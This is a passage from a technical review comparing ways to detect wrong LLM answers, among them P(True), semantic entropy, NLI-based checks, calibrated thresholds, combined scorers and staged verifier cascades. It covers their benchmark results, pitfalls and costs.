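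| TinyLlama 1.1B | ARC-Challenge | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

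The rise from 0.555 to 0.886 for the larger Qwen model is the largest gain in the study, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.293 to 0.369. But the averaged likelihood is a very weak baseline on ARC-Challenge, because its confidence depends heavily on the length of the options, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. For example, if the better of two options leads by 6 nats in total, the averages differ by 3 and the confidence is 0.95 when both options have two tokens, but the averages differ by only 0.6 and the confidence is 0.65 when both have ten.

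P(True)'s gain on ARC-Challenge shrinks to 0.13 when it is compared with the summed likelihood, which also needs only one pass. On TruthfulQA, the summed likelihood beats P(True) for all five models. This comparison is less direct because the summed likelihood picks its own answers and scores those. However, an operator would choose a whole procedure, including how answers are picked, and on TruthfulQA the summed likelihood separated right answers from wrong ones better without a second call.

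The weak results for TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill on ARC-Challenge are weak evidence about self-evaluation in general. Both models chose the right option only about 28% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they seem to have had little usable knowledge in this format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill also normally reasons before it answers, but here it had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Yeom and colleagues similarly saw P(True) collapse when they read the first token from a model in thinking mode without letting it think.

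TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA is well below chance, so it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. If *OpenHalDet* reports whichever scoring direction gives the higher value, the same result would appear there as 0.637.

Prompt wording mattered little on ARC-Challenge, where asking the model to "audit" the answer changed P(True)'s AUROC by at most 0.026. On TruthfulQA, the same change raised it from 0.548 to 0.620 for the smaller Qwen model. This moved P(True) from below the averaged likelihood to just above it, so which method ranked higher depended on the prompt.

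### Why newer models may favour P(True)

Differences in the P(True) prompt cannot explain why the ranking reversed after 2024. P(True) won in *OpenHalDet* without worked examples, after losing in the early studies that included them. Kadavath and colleagues found that examples and samples generally help P(True), so this difference should have favoured it in the early studies.

A better explanation is that the models judging the answers improved. The OPT models were trained only to predict text, and a question about whether a proposed answer is true is an unusual prompt for them. The models in *OpenHalDet* are instruction-tuned and far more recent, so even one with 3 billion parameters should handle such a question more easily.

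The multiple-choice study offers some direct evidence that P(True) depends on the model judging the answers. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) rose from 0.765 with the smaller Qwen model to 0.886 with the larger one, while the averaged likelihood stayed at about 0.56. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, about the same size as the larger Qwen, did poorly, so size alone does not make a model a good judge. Farquhar and colleagues also used chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, and P(True) still scored below semantic entropy. Better judges can therefore explain only part of the reversal, and the rest must come from the low scores of semantic entropy in the newer benchmark.

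### Why semantic entropy scored so low

Li and colleagues drew five samples, while the early studies drew ten. Using fewer samples probably made detection slightly worse, but Farquhar and colleagues consider about five to be plenty. Li and colleagues also used a temperature of 1.0, which is higher than the 0.5 that worked best for Kuhn and colleagues.

Sample-based NLI provides a check on both points, because in *OpenHalDet* it uses the same five samples, at the same temperature, and the same classifier as semantic entropy. The classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, which Li and colleagues adopted because the usual DeBERTa model did not run on their system. On TriviaQA, sample-based NLI averages 0.86, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. The samples and the classifier clearly contain enough information to find many of the errors, so the way semantic entropy combines them must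 lose some of that information.

Part of the loss may come from how the answers were grouped. Kuhn and colleagues put the question before each answer, but *OpenHalDet* doesn't mention this step in its description of semantic entropy. It also doesn't mention replacing option letters with their text, as Li and colleagues did for sample-based NLI. If the classifier had to decide whether "B" entails "C", the groups would be close to arbitrary.

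Results from a much simpler method support this suspicion. Lexical similarity, which measures only how much the samples' wording overlaps, averages 0.645 over all 17 datasets, against 0.599 for semantic entropy, and scores higher on all four models. In the 2023 paper, semantic entropy had beaten a similar measure of word overlap. If grouping by meaning does worse than measuring shared words, the grouping is probably not working as intended.

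### Long answers and step-by-step reasoning

The gap between the two sampling methods is widest on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where the prompt asks the model to reason step by step. Sample-based NLI scores 0.833 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.826 on Llama 3.2 3B. On the same samples, semantic entropy scores 0.515 and 0.503, no better than guessing.

Long solutions that reach the same result by different steps rarely entail each other in full, so each may end up in its own group. The entropy then depends only on how the program weights the samples. *OpenHalDet* derives the weights from the log-probability of each whole sample, which can differ enormously between long texts.

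Suppose five solutions have log-probabilities of −40, −45, −50, −52 and −60. The first is about 150 times as likely as the second, so it receives more than 99% of the weight. Even if all five give different results, the entropy is only 0.04 nats, compared with 1.61 if the samples are weighted equally. The model would appear nearly certain when its samples all disagree. This calculation assumes that the stored log-probabilities are sums over tokens, as the description suggests. Weighting the samples equally would avoid the problem, as would dividing each log-probability by the solution's length, which Kuhn and colleagues did in some cases.

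A verifier for mathematical answers could also extract the final result from each sample and group only the results. Five long solutions would then become five numbers, which a program can compare without a classifier. *OpenHalDet* applies every method to the full text, so it does not show how well semantic entropy would work on extracted results.

These details make the benchmark weak evidence against semantic entropy as a method. It is better evidence of how one implementation performs, without adjustment, on 17 kinds of text. An operator who installs a ready-made version may well use it this way.

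### What counts as a wrong answer

AUROC scores depend on which answers are labelled correct, and the studies labelled them differently. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference, was above 0.3. This rule can reject correct answers because they are long. If Rouge-L is the usual F1 score, which balances precision and recall, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 2/7, or 0.29, against the reference "Canberra" and counts as wrong. The rule can also accept wrong answers, since "1 October 1997" scores 0.67 against the reference "1 October 1998".

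Errors in the correctness labels can favour one detector over another. Plain predictive entropy sums the surprisal of every token, so it tends to be higher for long answers. If the labels also tend to mark long correct answers as wrong, this inflates the detector's score. Random labelling errors do less to distort the ranking of detectors. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, swapping 10% of the labels at random reduces an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.82 and one of 0.70 to 0.66, but leaves their order unchanged.

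Kuhn and colleagues checked their rule for marking answers correct against human judgment on 200 answers per dataset. The two agreed on 96% of answers for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA. When they repeated the comparison with stricter rules, semantic entropy's lead over length-normalised entropy stayed between 0.020 and 0.026 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, requiring an exact match cut the model's measured accuracy from 82% to 65% and the lead from 0.014 to 0.002. The choice of rule can therefore nearly eliminate the small lead on CoQA, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between semantic entropy and P(True).

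In *OpenHalDet*, GPT-4o-mini labels each answer by comparing it with the reference answers. This handles paraphrase much better than word overlap does, but it fits some tasks poorly. A program is right if it passes its tests, but as the paper describes it, the judge reads the code rather than running it. A summary can be accurate without resembling the reference summary. Every signal in the table above scores low on summaries, and unreliable labels could be one reason.

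Li and colleagues cite earlier re-evaluations, including one by Janiak and colleagues (2025), to support the general point that inconsistent test conditions make published detector scores hard to compare. They use the same answers and labels for every detector, which removes that problem within a study, but errors in the labels could still favour one type of detector.

### Detecting hard questions instead of wrong answers

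A detector can also have a high AUROC without using any information about the answer. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. A detector that gives every easy question one score and every hard question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.81, which is higher than most of the results in this section.

Predictive and semantic entropy partly measure how difficult a question is, because they give each question one score whichever answer the user sees. P(True) and sample-based NLI score a specific answer, but their scores can also reflect difficulty. For example, a model may give lower P(True) scores to every answer on an obscure subject.

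Knowing which questions are hard is valuable if a system only has to decide which ones to leave unanswered. It is much less valuable when all the questions are hard, because the easy cases that raised the AUROC are gone. It is useless for choosing between "Sydney" and "Canberra" as answers to the same question. Entropy is the same for both answers, so its AUROC in that test is exactly 0.5. None of the three studies reports how the other signals perform there.

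### What would settle the ranking

A decisive comparison would have to include a well-implemented version of every signal. It would test P(True) with and without worked examples, using a single-token verdict and summing the probabilities of the label variants. Semantic entropy would be computed with the question placed before each answer, once with samples weighted equally and once with samples weighted by probability. Evidence-based NLI would be tested with the correct passage and with whatever a search returns, to separate classifier errors from search failures. The comparison would also include perplexity, answer length and a score based on the question alone, to show how much of each result a trivial method could achieve.

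The answers should come from several current models, with and without reasoning. People should label at least a sample of them, and any programs among them should be run against their tests. The results should list changing and consistent errors separately, because a change in their proportions can reverse the ranking of the methods. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy beat P(True) by 0.09 on changing errors and lost to it by 0.20 on consistent ones. With those figures, the two would tie if about 69% of the errors were changing, and P(True) would do better if the share were lower.

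The comparison would also need far more answers than some existing comparisons used. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a gap of 0.03 between two detectors could be due to chance unless their scores on the same answers are correlated. Many of the differences in the tables above are 0.03 or smaller.

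## Thresholds and combinations in a verifier module

A verifier module has to act on each answer as it arrives, so even a score that ranks answers well needs a threshold. The best threshold depends on how harmful it is to accept a hallucinated answer compared with rejecting a correct one.

### What a threshold weighs

Suppose that showing a wrong answer costs $C_w$ and withholding a right one costs $C_r$. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, showing it costs $(1-p)C_w$ on average and withholding it costs $pC_r$. The system should therefore show the answer when

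$$p>\frac{C_w}{C_w+C_r}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when a wrong answer is as bad as withholding a right one, and 0.9 when it is nine times as bad. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, add that the threshold depends on the scorer and the dataset, so an operator cannot copy one from another system.

The formula needs a calibrated probability, which none of the three signals reliably supplies, so the operator needs labelled answers from the intended use. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) score a set of labelled answers and choose the loosest threshold that keeps the share of wrong answers among those shown within a target error rate.

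Choosing a threshold on a small labelled set is unreliable. If 200 labelled answers pass the threshold and 10 are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 9%. The true rate is also more likely to be above the target than below it, because the procedure selects thresholds whose error rate happened to be low on that set.

### The same detector when errors are rare

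Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a detector flags 75% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. It flags 150 wrong answers and 120 right ones, so 56% of the flagged answers are wrong. The system keeps the other 730 answers, of which 50 (6.8%) are wrong.

A better generator might make only 50 errors. The same detector would then flag about 37 wrong answers and 143 right ones, so only about 21% of the flagged answers would be wrong. This can happen even if the detector's AUROC stays the same. The answers it kept would be 98.5% correct, compared with 95% for all answers without a detector.

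Whether the detector is still worth using depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If showing a wrong answer is as bad as withholding a right one, and withholding a wrong answer does no harm, the detector reduces the number of mistakes from 200 to 170 when 20% of answers are wrong, but raises it from 50 to 155 when 5% are. For the detector to break even, showing a wrong answer must be at least 0.8 times as bad as withholding a right one in the first case, and 3.8 times as bad in the second. An operator who upgrades the generator should therefore set the threshold again, even if the detector is the same.

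### Why calibration needs labels

P(True) still needs labelled answers, even though it is meant to be a probability. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of a model's calibration error without labels.

The argument compares two possible worlds in which the same 1,000 answers all have a P(True) of 0.9. In one world 900 of them are right, so the scores are perfectly calibrated, while in the other only 400 are right, so the calibration error is 0.5. Any method that uses only the questions, answers and scores must give the same estimate of the calibration error in both worlds, because these inputs are identical, so the estimate is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Drawing more samples does not help, because the samples are also the same in both worlds. Wang's general bound, an error of at least 0.5, requires a more extreme case, such as a model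 that is certain of answers that might all be wrong.

Wang also applies the bound to judgements by other language models. This is correct as a worst case, since the proof allows any pattern of right and wrong answers, including one in which a knowledgeable judge is usually mistaken. In practice a strong judge's verdicts are informative, but an operator needs labelled answers to establish how far to trust them.

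The proof is consistent with P(True) being well calibrated and separating right answers from wrong ones. In Wang's own tests of three models on MMLU, confidence rose with accuracy (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95). An operator without labels can still withhold the tenth of answers with the lowest P(True), which will probably remove more errors than withholding a random tenth. But the operator cannot know how many errors remain, or whether nine in ten answers with a score of 0.9 are correct.

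An operator also cannot safely reuse calibration from a benchmark. In the example above, an unflagged answer was correct 93.2% of the time with the weaker generator and 98.5% with the better one, although the detector behaved identically with both.

Rare errors also make labels less informative. If 1% of answers are wrong, a random set of 100 labelled answers contains no errors 37% of the time. The share of errors that a detector catches is even harder to estimate, since only the wrong answers count. With 400 labelled answers, a catch rate of 75% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if 20% of answers are wrong and 10 points if 5% are wrong. Wang shows that choosing which confidence levels to label is more efficient than labelling at random. For a verifier, the obvious answers to label first are those with scores near the threshold.

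### Why one signal is not enough

P(True), entropy and evidence-based NLI miss different errors, so an operator who used collected labels to pick the best single signal and drop the others would waste information.

In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared detectors that mostly use the generator's own signals with checkers that search Wikipedia. They tested both on answers from two models to six sets of factual questions. When one method misjudged an answer, another of the same kind was right about half the time, while a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time.

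The table gives AUROC averaged over the six sets. The evidence checker is a fine-tuned BERT classifier that takes the question, the answer and the retrieved passages as input.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.451 | 0.674 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.715 | 0.661 |
| Evidence checker | 0.719 | 0.651 |
| Evidence checker and entropy combined | 0.769 | 0.702 |

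P(True) was the best of the three single methods on Qwen but worse than guessing on Llama, so an operator who relied on the Qwen results would have chosen the wrong method for Llama. The combination beat all three on both models. However, adding a weak method can lower the score. When Su and colleagues combined entropy with a language model that judged answers against retrieved passages, the average on Llama was 0.705, slightly below entropy alone.

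### A weighted average of several scorers

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a simple way to combine signals. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average,

$$\hat s=\sum_k w_k s_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k=1$$

The scorers compare sampled answers, read token probabilities or have a language model rate the answer from 0 to 100, all without using documents. An optimisation program finds the scorer weights that work best on a set of graded answers.

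The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of six question-answering benchmarks, of which two had numerical answers, two multiple-choice and two open. Four closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) answered each question once and then 15 more times. The researchers tuned the weighted average on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest. It had a higher AUROC than the best single scorer in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and the best F1 score in 16.

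Two of the scorers use an NLI model. One averages the probability that the samples do not contradict the answer, and the other rescales count-based semantic entropy. One of these two was the best of the scorers that compare samples in 18 of the 24 combinations. Among all the single scorers, one that compares samples came first in 11 combinations, a language-model judge in 8 and a token-probability score in 5, which is another reason not to choose a scorer in advance.

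Comparing samples failed almost completely when the samples hardly varied. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its answer word for word in 99% to 100% of samples, and withholding the answers with low agreement did not improve accuracy. The four generators are old, and if newer models vary their answers less, the best weights will shift towards the other scorers.

The tuned average needs labels, so it is not zero-shot. For operators without labels, the accompanying software, described in *UQLM* (2025), provides default weights. If the operator chooses no scorers, the software combines exact agreement between samples, the NLI score for non-contradiction and the generator's judgment of its own answer. This combination needs only text access, so it can be used with any model that allows repeated requests.

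### When a contradiction should override the average

A weighted average treats every signal as fallible, which suits signals from the same generator but not decisive evidence. For example, the generator that answers "Sydney" with probability 0.97 gets a non-contradiction score of 0.95 from its samples. Suppose that P(True) is 0.73 and that a reference sentence naming Canberra gives "Sydney" a support score of 0.03. The equal-weight average of the non-contradiction, P(True) and support scores is 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept the answer even though a good source clearly contradicts it.

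Results from citation checking suggest a better rule. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented references, compares several ways to combine lookups in three sources:

| Rule for flagging a reference | Invented references caught | Valid references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any source lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Fewer than half the sources confirm it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| All three sources lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |
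| Tool that uses absence from all sources and contradictions | 82.0% | 5.1% |

Counting missing records means accepting either many false alarms or many missed errors. The tool in the last row also looks for contradictions and largely avoids this trade-off. References are easier to check than general claims because their titles, authors and years either match a record or do not. Still, the result supports rejecting a claim based on a trusted source's contradiction alone, and averaging the other signals when the source does not address the claim.

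### Adding the generator's internal activations

An operator who runs an open-weight model can also use its activations, which contain information that the text and token probabilities do not. Phillips and colleagues pair semantic entropy with a correctness probe, which uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether its answer will be right. They combine the two scores with a logistic regression. The method needs white-box access, as well as labelled answers to train the probe and set the threshold.

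The tests covered four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with trivia, biomedical and medical questions. Neither semantic entropy nor the probe was best for every model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.813 for the probe. For Qwen3 4B the probe did better, with 0.888 against 0.844. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, so entropy could not rank them, but the probe gave them different scores.

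Ties at zero entropy limit how far any threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 90 of those are wrong. The strictest threshold that shows any answers shows all 600, with an error rate of 15%. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit with Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, where entropy-based methods could not bring the error rate down to 15% without refusing nearly every question. Adding the probe lowered that limit.

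The combination usually improved ranking and brought the actual error rate closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set, where the probe was hard to calibrate. The probe takes only the question as input, so like entropy it cannot help choose between "Sydney" and "Canberra" as answers.

Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, use the model's verdict on its answer in a less direct way. Their method, LaaB, treats that verdict as another output that may be wrong. During training it works as follows:

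1. The model answers a question and then says "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer is true.
2. One detector uses internal signals from the answer to predict whether the answer is right.
3. Another detector uses internal signals from the verdict to predict whether the verdict is right.
4. The training procedure penalises the two detectors when their predictions conflict.

In the last step, a "Yes" verdict on "Sydney" that is probably wrong implies that "Sydney" is probably wrong, while a "No" verdict that is probably wrong implies that it is probably right. After training, only the detector for the answer runs, so a deployed system does not need a verdict.

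LaaB raised the average accuracy of SAPLMA, an existing detector based on hidden states, by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 77.5%, while the model's plain yes-or-no verdicts were right 64.6% of the time. Most of the 12.9-point improvement over the plain verdicts comes from SAPLMA itself.

LaaB needs labelled answers and white-box access, so only the provider of a closed model could use it on that model. The labelled answers should also come from questions similar to the ones LaaB will be used on. When Mi and colleagues trained on three other datasets and tested on MMLU, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers) was 59.3, compared with 71.8 after training on MMLU.

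### Checking in stages

Running every signal on every answer is often more than the operator can afford. A staged verifier, or cascade, runs an inexpensive check first and sends only some answers on. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per answer and a share $\beta$ goes on to the second, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+\beta c_2$$

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general formula for average compute per answer with any number of stages. If the first check takes 1 unit of compute, the second takes 20, and a quarter of answers go on to the second, the average is 6 units per answer, compared with 21 for running both checks every time.

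Xue and colleagues built a staged verifier from the two distances described earlier:

1. Draw ten answers from the generator and compute their average disagreement with an NLI model.
2. Accept the answer if disagreement is below a lower threshold, and flag it if disagreement is above an upper one.
3. For the answers in between, draw ten answers from the second model and measure how far they disagree with the generator's.
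4. Accept or flag the answer by comparing this second score with a threshold of its own.

They chose the thresholds using 400 labelled answers per dataset. Thresholds from different questions in the same dataset worked nearly as well as thresholds from the test questions themselves. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, calling it for every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. The table gives the share of questions that needed a second-stage check to keep a given part of that gain:

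| Dataset | 70% of the gain | 90% of the gain | 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 48.5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 43.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 39.5% | 65.0% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain therefore saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls to the second model, while accepting 70% of the gain can save more than half. The second stage can still require far more computation than the first. When a 70-billion-parameter model checks a 7-billion-parameter generator, it adds about ten times the first stage's computation if it checks every question, and nearly eight times if it checks 78.5% of them.

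Limiting the use of the second stage can reduce errors as well as cost. When the second model was weaker than the generator, Xue and colleagues got the best results by sending it an intermediate share of questions, because beyond that point its mistakes outweighed its benefits. *HALLMARK* includes a cascade in which the first stage settled 882 of 1,119 references and passed on the other 237. The benchmark's report notes that this limits both how many errors the second stage can correct and how many it can introduce.

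The first stage can use a single-token P(True), which takes far less computation than drawing ten samples but may route answers poorly if the generator is small. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained little from checking its own answers to decide when to defer to an 8-billion-parameter one.

If the evidence is already available, an NLI model can serve as a first stage that takes less compute. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a pipeline that accepts the NLI model's verdict only when its confidence exceeds 0.99 and sends other claims to a large language model. The pipeline accepted the NLI verdict for about 40% of claims on two fact-checking datasets, and those verdicts were correct 98.5% and 90.1% of the time. Overall accuracy was practically the same as when the language model checked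 every claim. The strict threshold mattered because, on one dataset, the NLI model's accuracy was only about 68% when its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95.

### Confident errors that skip the second stage

A serious weakness of the design by Xue and colleagues is that it accepts any answer on which the generator's samples agree, so a consistent error never reaches the second model. If the generator outputs the wrong answer "Sydney" with probability 0.97, the verifier usually accepts it without calling the second model, which could expose the error. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that agreement makes a correct answer likely but does not guarantee it.

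Suppose, as an invented example, that 680 of 1,000 answers pass the first stage because the samples agree, and that 80 of those 680 are wrong. The error rate among the 680 is 11.8%, and no improvement to the second stage can lower it. Tightening the lower threshold does little, because many consistent errors have the lowest possible score.

A better rule sends an answer for further checks if any of several dissimilar signals casts doubt on it, instead of relying on agreement between samples alone. One such signal is a low P(True), which still detects some errors that the model repeats across samples. Another is disagreement between the generator's answer and a single answer from a second model, as judged by an NLI model. *SAC3* (2023) describes a more thorough version, which samples both models' answers to the original question and to rephrased versions of it.

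Suppose the second model disagrees with two-thirds of the 80 confident errors and a fifth of the 600 confident right answers. These are roughly the rates at which Haiku withheld approval from Sonnet's unanimous answers in the study by Sedoc and colleagues. About 53 errors and 120 right answers then go to evidence-based NLI. If that check rejects 75% of the errors and 15% of the right answers, as in the earlier example, it catches 40 errors and wrongly rejects 18 right answers. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 11.8% to 6.4%. Running 173 evidence checks on randomly chosen confident answers would catch only about 15 errors.

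The rule requires one short answer from the second model for every question, compared with ten in the original second stage. It still misses errors that both models share and errors for which the search finds no useful passage. For questions where a mistake would be serious, the operator can skip the routing and check every answer against evidence. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) similarly recommends escalating high-risk cases as well as uncertain ones.

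Some answers remain unresolved after the last stage, and the operator must decide in advance whether to show, flag or withhold them. In the *HALLMARK* cascade, Claude Sonnet left 84 of the 1,119 references undecided and GPT-5.4 left 22, so this choice matters much more with some models than others. People should also review a small random sample of the answers that every stage accepted. This review will catch few errors directly, but it is the only way to measure how many confident errors get through, and it provides new labels for resetting the thresholds.
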